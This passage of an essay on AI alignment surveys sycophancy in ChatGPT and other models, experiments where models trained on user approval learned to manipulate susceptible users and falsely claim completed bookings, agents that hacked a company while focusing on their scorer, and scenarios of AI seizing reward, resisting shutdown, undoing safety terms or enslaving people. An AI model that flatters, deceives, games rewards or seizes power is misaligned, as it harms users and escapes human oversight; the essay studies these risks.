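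Turner answered that working everything out from a fixed goal at every step is slower than relying on stored habits. He added that people, our only examples of general intelligence, don't think that way. Another participant thought it depended on the training, because a general problem-solver is very useful to a network that has to learn a huge variety of tasks but of little use to one that only has to make somebody smile.

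Early habits might also become permanent. An AI begins to earn rewards before it understands where they come from, so it first learns to pursue things that usually lead to reward. Suppose pursuing one of these things earns 90% of the available reward. Aiming directly at the reward would earn only about 1.1 times as much, which may not be enough to displace a habit with a long record of success. The participant who proposed this thought the AI was very unlikely to settle on either the smile or the button, since one comes right after the other. They thought it would more likely value something earlier in the chain, among the things that make you smile, and possibly something very strange.

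Yudkowsky also expects strange goals, ones harder to describe than the molecular smiley faces he has used as an illustration. In his scenario, developers try to teach an AI something modest, such as obeying orders safely, and appear to succeed, but its preferences are spread across neural networks in a form that nobody can really read.

The table shows why these disagreements matter for people.

| What training leaves behind | What the AI pursues | What it needs people for |
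|---|---|---|
| A desire for reward | Control of whatever sets the reward | Nothing, once it has control |
| A goal close to what earned the reward | Smiles or approval | Possibly a lot, if no substitute counts |
| Many habits | Different things in different situations | Unclear, though some habits may involve company |
| A strange goal | Something that accompanied approval in training | Probably nothing, unless people happen to satisfy it best |

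Only a goal about smiles or approval clearly fits Premise 1. Some researchers expect a more intelligent system to merge its habits into broader goals. Those habits might develop into a goal about smiles or approval, but they might also merge into one that doesn't require people. One researcher who had often told stories like that of the paralysed face explained that he meant to show that nobody knew how to rule out such an outcome, not to predict it. Being unable to rule it out is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make this particular goal likely.

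### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

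The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 4 and 9. If the user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. With these scores, the flattering answer wins whenever user ratings count for more than 37.5%.

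OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval, which had helped to make the model flattering. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it decided to trust the users and release the model.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from its account how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show that GPT-4o wanted anyone's approval. Training had made flattering answers more likely, which could happen with or without such a desire.

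### Models that learned whom to manipulate

An experiment can isolate the effect of training for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models with users' approval as the reward. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the answers the simulated users liked most and away from those they liked least.

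They tried this in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when the model supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
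- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many real people would welcome hard truths, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

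For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible to harmful encouragement. Sensible advice pleases 20% of these users and 80% of the rest, while harmful encouragement pleases 90% of these users and 10% of the rest.

| What the model does | Susceptible users who approve | Other users who approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Encourages everyone | 18 | 98 | 116 |
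| Encourages only susceptible users | 18 | 784 | 802 |

The last method gets the most approval, but only 14 more thumbs-up per 1,000 users than sensible advice. A developer who looked only at average approval would think the model was slightly better.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. They mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total, but the therapy model stayed harmful. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking model from lying about bookings. But that model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models.

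In a further test, Williams and colleagues let a therapy model reason privately before it answered. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If this reasoning reflects what drove the model, its goal was still to help people, but it had a badly distorted idea of what helps. The researchers warn, however, that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

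The experiment was limited to simulated users and small models, although the same kind of harm appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the main one. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. So the model had little chance to learn plans that take a long time to work, such as making a user more dependent over several months.

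Williams and colleagues compare the targeted behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response triggered only by a certain cue. That seems closer to Turner's habits tied to particular situations than to a general desire for approval. However, the harmful behaviour often carried over to settings where the model had not learned it, so it was more than a set of isolated reactions.

### Flattery in newer models

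Flattery is also common in models trained for ordinary use. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts, which were either requests for advice or descriptions of what people had done or might do. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

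Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 of them discussed a quarrel from their own lives in a live conversation with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people generally rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more inclined to use the flattering model again.

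These experiments tested how people perceive sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) had criticized research on sycophancy for not doing this. People liked the answers that made them less willing to mend a quarrel, so a company that trained a model on their ratings would get more of those answers. The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, though, so some of the difference may reflect people's dislike of criticism.

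In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 responses from newer models to compare the programming interface that most researchers use with the app that ordinary users see. For most of their measures, they used Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the writer, and checked whether the model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. The table combines these measures with another test, in which they gave the model both sides of the same quarrel.

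| Model | Sycophantic responses, programming interface | Sycophantic responses, app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The percentages are high partly because softened criticism, which may be ordinary tact, counts as sycophancy. The test with both sides of a quarrel is stricter, because a model counts as sycophantic only if it tells each side they are not at fault. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of quarrels through the programming interface, but in 43% through the app. Even this test can mislead, since a model that never blamed anybody would score 100% without favouring the person it was talking to.

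A model with one strong goal of winning approval would presumably pursue it however people reach the model. A swing of 39 percentage points suggests instead that the behaviour depends on the setting, although an app may add instructions that hide what the model would otherwise do. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also points towards separate habits, arguing that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user are not a single behaviour inside the model.

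### From behaviour to a final goal

There is good evidence that approval shapes how AI systems behave, but no comparable evidence that any of them has a stable final goal about human responses, meaning one that it would keep pursuing after it had taken power and no longer needed anyone's approval. Flattery alone doesn't show that a chatbot has such a goal. It might flatter because it wants approval, because it wants to help and misjudges how, or because it has a habit of agreeing with people. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find out whether it plans ahead to win approval, and whether it still seeks approval when that conflicts with everything else it learned.

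Nobody seems to have published a probability that training will produce such a goal, or that the goal would lead to captivity instead of extinction. The nearest figure is Turner's, on a broader question. He was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an AI that, once it had settled its values, would maximize only familiar quantities such as happy people, diamonds or reward. He expected its values to include stranger things too, such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

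The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI goals will be alien. Evolution could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But a language model learns human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from text before developers start rewarding it, so training can build its motives out of them. Understanding a concept does not make an AI care about it, but Carlsmith thinks early understanding makes caring more likely.

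His argument is mostly reassuring, but it also makes premise 1 more plausible. A model that has learned what honesty is has also learned what praise and contentment are. If training builds motives out of familiar concepts, it could produce a desire for approval as well as a desire to be helpful. An AI that wanted approval and understood exactly what a person is would be less likely to accept molecular smiley faces as a substitute.

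Carlsmith also noted that some current systems deceive people or resist being switched off, but mostly for reasons that people can recognize, such as being helpful, playing a character or finishing a task. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue to pursue an alien goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly concerned with how their test's scorer worked, which is a goal about the scorer and not about people.

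Carlsmith doesn't think safety requires an AI to have fully human motives. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. Likewise, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it reliably refused to deceive people or take power from them. He distinguishes how much an AI wants power from how strongly it objects to the means of getting it. An AI that loved smiles but strongly objected to acting without permission might keep telling jokes to make people smile rather than seize power to produce more smiles.

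The AI would have to keep this objection in situations that training never covered, and strange motives make it harder to predict whether it will. It might also find a way to gain power that its objections don't quite cover, as Bostrom's machine did when it moved from facial muscles to the brain. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals in an AI smarter than people.

### Rewards from people's bodies and lives

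Some researchers want to rely less on ratings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, predict that the next generation of AI systems will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes rewards they propose, such as a person's resting heart rate or test results. People could still give feedback, but they would base it on what happened to them, such as how a cake tasted or how they felt after a workout.

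This would correct a flaw in ratings. In the booking experiment, users approved of a false claim because they didn't yet know they had no ticket. If they had rated the service on the day of the trip, they would have given it a thumbs-down for lying. Flattering advice about a quarrel would also look worse to someone who rated it a year later, after losing a friend.

But a measurement taken from a person's body is still only a proxy for their welfare. Suppose a man's resting heart rate is 72, and a health assistant earns 1 point for each beat per minute it lowers that rate. Three months of exercise lower it to 62, which earns 10 points, and he feels better. A drug lowers it to 52 in a day, which earns 20 points, but leaves him dizzy and tired. Asking him how he feels would expose the problem, unless the assistant could also influence his answer. Such rewards are similar to Hibbard's 2001 plan,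 which involved predictions of people's health.

Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan for making such an AI safe. He says AI safety researchers understood almost everything in his critique fifteen years earlier. He thinks nobody knows how to write a reward that would keep a superintelligence from trying to kill its programmers and users, but that a solution probably exists, because some very intelligent and ambitious people have good values.

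Byrnes's warning concerns a different kind of AI from today's chatbots. Most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from the human text it learned to predict, and rewards then adjust that behaviour. In the systems he discusses, nearly all behaviour comes from rewards, which continue while the AI is in use. If Silver and Sutton are right that such systems are coming, evidence from chatbots may be of little use for predicting their goals.

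Byrnes expects an AI of this type to want whatever noticeable things in the world usually come just before its reward. An AI that gets reward when somebody presses a button would want the button pressed, and would probably seize the button if it could. It would not necessarily want to cut the wire behind the wall and send the reward signal itself, even if it understood the wiring. He compares this to knowing how an addictive drug works without wanting to take it. By the same reasoning, an AI that gets reward from smiles could come to want smiles, which makes premise 1 more plausible for these systems than for chatbots.

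Continued learning would correct some of the AI's mistakes. If it played itself a video of a smiling face and got no reward, it would learn that videos don't earn reward. If its smile detector accepted the video, it would learn to prefer videos and stop valuing people. Byrnes notes that this correction can fail when an action is irreversible. For example, an AI might replace everyone with mannequins before learning that its detector rejects them.

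## Whether almost succeeding is more dangerous than failing

An AI with a more accurate concept of a person may keep people alive without treating them well. Tomasik raises a more general version of this worry. Human values are a tiny part of the range of possible goals, and most goals far from them, such as maximizing paperclips, don't involve creatures like us. As engineers bring an AI's goal closer to human values, they become more likely to miss those values only slightly, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal has more reason to create beings that can suffer than one with a very different goal.

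In one of Tomasik's two examples, which he calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill all the space it can reach with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are abnormal and may suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The error could be as small as confusing wanting with liking, but the AI would repeat it in every mind it made. Tomasik considers the example too simple to be a forecast.

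Teaching the AI to care about animals might make this worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a person about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's crude count, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the resources needed to simulate one person. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person. By their standards, a universe of badly made cows would contain more suffering than a universe of badly made people.

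Good intentions sometimes cause harm like this without any AI. Tomasik's example is the Buddhist custom of freeing doomed animals, which has become a trade. Hunters trap birds, dealers sell them in bulk to organizations that want to release them, and the hunters wait nearby to catch them again. Hunters wouldn't trap birds for this trade if nobody cared about the birds. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he thinks this might not hold for a near-miss AI.

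### A risk that rises before it falls

Tomasik draws a curve of the risk of a near miss against the amount of alignment research, which aims to give AI the goals its makers want. On this curve, the risk is about zero with no research, because the AI's goal has nothing to do with human values. The risk peaks somewhere in the middle and falls back to zero with perfect research, because the AI gets the intended goal.

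A made-up model shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI has to learn both what a person is and what makes a person's life go well. Research gives it an equal and independent chance of learning each. If it doesn't learn what a person is, it uses substitutes and everyone dies. If it learns only what a person is, the result is a near miss.

| Chance of learning each | Extinction | Near miss | Success |
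|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Moving from 10% to 50% adds 16 percentage points to the chance of a near miss and 24 to the chance of success. If extinction has a value of zero, this is an improvement unless a near miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as success is good. Moving from 50% to 90% makes near misses rarer and success more common, so it helps however bad a near miss is.

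Nobody knows whether more alignment research would increase or reduce the danger. Tomasik doesn't conclude that people should do less of it. He points out that many value systems have a lot to gain from it, and he thinks research on avoiding near misses would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research.

Tomasik also doubts that near-miss AIs would cause more suffering than paperclip maximizers. A paperclip maximizer might simulate people and animals in unbearable pain if that helped it with some calculation, since its goal gives no weight to suffering. An AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive. It might also have such a distorted idea of consciousness that it created far fewer conscious beings than an AI with the right goal would. Still, Tomasik thinks a few kinds of near miss could be so terrible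 that they matter even if they are very unlikely.

### When happiness gets a minus sign

In his other example, SignFlip, a cosmic ray reverses the AI's goal. Error-correcting memory could prevent that accident, and Tomasik worries slightly more about human slips. In college he sometimes got a physics problem right except for a missing minus sign. During the 2016 US presidential election, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer told colleagues that a hackers' email was "legitimate" when, he says, he meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave the hackers access to campaign chairman John Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

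Reversing the sign on a reward for human happiness turns it into a reward for misery, provided the original reward scores misery lower than the absence of happiness. The reversed AI pursues whatever the original goal scores lowest, which for some goals is an empty world.

| Goal before the reversal | What scores lowest | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of smiles | No smiles | Extinction |
| Number of people alive | Nobody alive | Extinction |
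| Total happiness, with misery below zero | As many people as possible in the greatest possible misery | Far worse than extinction |
| Average happiness of present people, with the dead at −10, the lowest score | Everyone dead or in the greatest possible misery | Extinction, if killing is easier |

The last goal uses Hibbard's rule for the dead, which can keep people alive in misery when the sign is correct. If the sign is reversed, the rule protects them from something worse than death, because the death of a man in agony at −9 would bring the machine closer to its goal.

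If a paperclip maximizer's goal flips sign and it minimizes paperclips instead, it can't remove many from a future that would have had few anyway. But if an AI meant to reduce suffering flips, it could create vastly more suffering than there would otherwise be. Tomasik uses this difference in a calculation. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of all possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth. If the chance that its sign flips and it creates the maximum is greater than one in a million, giving it that goal increases expected suffering.

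The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and Tomasik doesn't draw a firm conclusion from it. He suspects that more concern about suffering is good overall, at least among people who can research these problems. He is less sure that engineers should explicitly write this concern into an AI.

### The sign error at OpenAI

OpenAI once reversed a reward by accident while training GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes this work by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues. Human raters chose the best of four samples of text, and the researchers trained the model to write more of what the raters liked. In one task, the model had to continue a passage in a positive tone.

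The training score had two parts, a reward for text that raters would like and a penalty for straying too far from the model's original way of writing. A bug reversed the sign of the whole score. This would usually produce gibberish, because the model would also earn points for straying from ordinary language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty a second time, so the penalty still kept the text readable.

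Made-up scores show the difference.

| Text | Reward | Penalty | Correct total | Whole total reversed | Only the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and readable | 5 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −6 |
| Obscene and readable | −9 | 2 | −11 | 11 | 7 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 20 | −23 | 23 | −17 |

The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Raters were judging the model's text throughout, but they had no way to stop the run. OpenAI suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line.

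OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output", but it was only the worst output on the raters' scale. Instructions for killing someone would have been worse than obscenity. Like the table of reversed goals, the accident illustrates that the damage depends on what the original goal scores lowest.

In the online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, someone asks whether this bug makes a far worse accident more likely. One participant who has run into the same mistake thinks it hardly does. If engineers trained an AI from scratch on the reverse of the intended goal, he would put the chance that it killed everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. He thinks it would most likely learn nothing, as had happened to him many times. Another participant lowered an initial estimate of roughly 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. That is still about 33 times the threshold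 in Tomasik's illustration, though both numbers are guesses.

The more optimistic participant makes an exception for an AI that is already very capable when engineers give it a goal, and that takes the goal literally. He doubts anyone will build such an AI, and says that if they did, specifying the right goal would be the larger problem. Others in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* expect routine checks to catch a reversed sign, or doubt people will hand the economy to a single AI trained in one go.

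GPT-2 was between his two cases. It had learned to write before it received any reward, which is why it could be fluently obscene. Developers still train language models in this order, and the models now know much more when the rewards begin. The estimate for an AI that knows nothing therefore doesn't fit them well. But a chatbot that suddenly became as unpleasant as possible would be easy to notice. The error would be more dangerous if it came late, in an AI capable of hiding it. The 2019 accident is therefore good evidence that sign errors happen and can leave a system competent, but only weak evidence that one could go unnoticed in a system powerful enough to take over.

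### Keeping an AI far from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky proposes that engineers keep an AI far from any design that would lead to something worse than extinction. Suppose an AI maximizes V, a complete and correct description of what humans value. A single error could make it minimize V instead. V also specifies the worst possible outcome, so anyone who wanted to extort something from the AI would know what to threaten.

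An obvious fix is to make the outcome the AI rates lowest a harmless one. Engineers could add a second term, W, to its utility function that assigns the lowest value to pieces of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on them. If the function's sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe in those pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips. Something similar happened by chance at OpenAI, where a flipped sign made a model produce obscene text because that was what its reward rated lowest.

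Yudkowsky thinks a capable AI would undo this fix. It would realize that nobody has a reason to make the paper except that its own goal treats the paper as terrible, so it would leave W out of its successor's goal. Engineers could instead have W penalize a harmless event that would sometimes happen anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, but they would have to weight W lightly enough that the AI didn't spend all its effort preventing the event.

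He prefers not to put V into an early AI at all. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved. If people trained it on labelled examples, they would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If its goal were reversed, the AI could still kill everyone, but the goal wouldn't single out anything worse. Hibbard's rule for the dead would have a similar effect.

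Yudkowsky accepts that engineers can't prevent extinction by keeping an AI's design far from dangerous ones. An AI powerful enough to save the world will always be close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 is close to one that gives −34. Engineers can only try to prevent the error. He argues that outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, so engineers can stay well away from them.

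A reader of Yudkowsky's article points out a drawback of this separation. An AI that labels death and worse fates alike would have no preference between extinction and endless torture, and it would refuse to help a dying patient who begged for death. An AI whose goal leaves out human welfare altogether also lacks the small motive to spare people on which Christiano and Greenblatt base their hopes, so separation may make extinction more likely even though it makes the worst outcomes less likely.

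Another reader doubts that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they hate. To learn that someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that much safety research nonetheless relies on models of human values learned from what people say, do or approve of. Some researchers would prefer an AI that knows little about people, because it would be worse at manipulating them. But such an AI would also be harder to supervise, since an AI that has to satisfy human supervisors tends to learn about them.

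One critic doubts that a design is dangerous just because it is close to a dangerous one. If a police analyst built a program to predict which crimes detectives will solve, nobody would forbid it for being close to a program that plans the perfect crime. The comparison is fair for a simple predictor, which doesn't act on its predictions. It's weaker for a powerful AI that uses its knowledge to pursue a goal, because a small change to the goal redirects everything the AI can do.

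Yudkowsky's principle also misses some dangerous goals if engineers apply it only to complete descriptions of human values. He says that outcomes worse than death require an AI that specifically aims at or identifies very bad states. An AI whose goal requires awake people with smiling faces does neither, but it could still leave them in lasting pain through neglect. Engineers would have to avoid such goals too, even though these goals contain no description of suffering that a flipped sign could turn into a target.

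The same problem can arise in modest designs, such as a proposed AI that keeps its human overseer comfortable and in control. Supporters argue that people who remain in charge can decide how to respond to threats and improve their decisions as they learn. A critic replies that the AI would then have a reason to keep people in protected bubbles, where an enemy could attack them to put pressure on the AI.

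### Telling the AI to love people

The opposite approach is to make human welfare central to the AI's goal. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes giving an AI the final goal of loving humanity. He starts from the familiar case of an AI that is told to maximize happiness and puts electrodes in people's brains, and argues that no one who loved us would do that.

He means the love that close friends and family feel, together with compassion for people in distress. Psychologists find that people in different cultures associate this love with trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. In one set of studies, people found it "very contradictory" to say that someone loved a person without caring about that person's well-being for its own sake. Requiring this kind of care would exclude every goal that refers to people but not to their welfare.

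Prinzing also argues that love isn't about maximizing anything. A surgeon who killed a healthy man and used his organs to save five patients couldn't claim to love the man. A loving AI might likewise refuse to force happiness on people even if doing so would maximize happiness. It would love everyone equally, so it wouldn't hurt one person to satisfy another's hatred. If two people insisted that it take sides, Prinzing suspects it would withdraw from both.

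Prinzing compares this proposal with Yudkowsky's earlier one, that an AI should do what people would jointly want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He notes that nobody has seen such an idealized person, whereas an AI could learn about love from real relationships. He also rejects telling an AI to discover what is morally right, because people disagree too much about morality for an AI to learn it from them.

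However, Prinzing explicitly assumes that engineers have already taught the AI what words such as "happiness" mean, which is most of what Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about. Hibbard had also wanted machines to feel unconditional love for all humans, but he ran into difficulty when he had to connect that love to something a machine could detect. Prinzing also admits that real relationships are imperfect examples, because some people love their children by smothering them.

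The AI also needs sound beliefs about what is good for people. A religious zealot may sincerely believe that he is helping someone by converting her by force. Prinzing expects a superintelligence to know better, and thinks that people mostly agree on what makes a life go well even when they disagree about why. They agree much less about whether artificial contentment is good for them, and a loving AI might go wrong there. An AI that loved people but misunderstood their welfare would keep them alive and might never stop interfering in their lives.

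Even a correct moral goal may not be enough to make an AI safe. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro considers rule-based morality, which looks attractive because it tells an AI not to harm people. He argues that the connection between moral alignment and safe behaviour is tenuous. Prinzing's surgeon example shows that love sometimes forbids harm, but engineers would still have to ensure that the AI treated those limits as binding.

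### An AI that serves only a few people

Prinzing's proposal requires an AI to love everyone equally. An AI that instead did exactly what a few powerful people wanted would be a success for those people but a near miss for everyone else.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He asks what would be best for people who already exist and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In February 2026, a reader objected on a forum that Bostrom considers only three possibilities: people live and die as now, AI gives everyone a much longer life, or AI kills everyone. The reader adds a fourth, in which AI does something much worse than killing everyone, such as leaving large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. He or she considers such outcomes typical of many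 near misses, and thinks it is becoming more probable by the day that the powerful will align AI to themselves and rule over everybody else forever, which is one of these near misses.

With made-up numbers, suppose a woman has 40 healthy years left without superintelligence. With it, she has a 50% chance of 1,000 healthy years and a 50% chance of being killed at once, for an average of 500. Now suppose her chance of being killed is only 40%, but she also has a 10% chance of 1,000 years of servitude. If a healthy year is worth 1 and a year of servitude is worth −1, her average falls to 400, still far above 40. She should refuse the gamble only if a year of servitude is worse than −4.6. Leaving out servitude therefore doesn't by itself refute Bostrom's conclusion, but it could if servitude were likely enough or bad enough.

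Other readers questioned whether rulers would want servants, since machines that do every job better than people remove the economic reason for servitude. The critic answered that powerful people also enjoy feeling dominant, citing kings who made their subjects call them "Your Majesty". A ruler with that desire needs living people, and so does an AI if its goal requires sincere approval and it accepts no substitute.

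Another reader imagined a milder result, a luxurious world in which everyone has been brainwashed into thanking the emperor for eternal life, and considered it arguably much better than the present world, with its death and suffering. The critic had no specific horror in mind but believed that absolute power over other people would turn out badly. This near miss doesn't require any mistake about what humans value, so better methods of aligning AI wouldn't prevent it and would make it easier for whoever controlled the AI to get what they wanted.

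### The height of the fall

Safety work might also make things worse by letting people build more powerful AI before anything goes wrong. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), compare this to helping a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. With the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

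Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

They present this as a puzzle rather than a policy proposal, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. They suggest that the harm from AI may have no such limit, since AI could "enslave and torture us for eternity" instead of killing us. If extinction were the worst possible outcome, their argument would lose its force once AI was powerful enough to cause it.

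Safety measures could still be worth having if they sometimes prevent the fall. Suppose that without chalk the climber certainly falls from 4 feet, and with it she might fall from 10. If the damage is proportional to height, the chalk is worth using when it has more than a 60% chance of preventing the fall. If the damage rises with the square of the height, the chance must be more than 84%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good, because it depends on fallible people and devices. It also requires great precision, while an AI can do enormous damage without any. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and the later that happened, the more powerful the AI would be.

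Their focus on the first failure is a weakness, as one of their own examples shows. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack to succeed kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is obviously right. They answer that an AI catastrophe isn't certain, unlike the later attacks, and that safety measures might make it happen sooner by attracting money to AI. Both points depend on facts about AI development that the argument can't settle.

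One reader of Cappelen and colleagues replies that the main safety measure people such as Yudkowsky argue for is to halt AI development. Cappelen and colleagues' argument applies best to measures that instead make AI safe enough to keep building, and a partly successful alignment method could be one of them.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the danger grows as the AI becomes more powerful, while Tomasik argues that it grows as the AI's goal gets closer to human values. A method that had both effects could lead to a very powerful AI with a nearly correct goal.

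Some people who give priority to preventing s-risks conclude only that researchers should be selective about alignment methods. If alignment is so hard that nobody has a promising method, catastrophe is likely anyway, and researchers should at least avoid desperate last attempts that are unusually likely to end in a near miss. If alignment is easier, several methods might work, and researchers can choose the one that stays furthest from outcomes worse than extinction.
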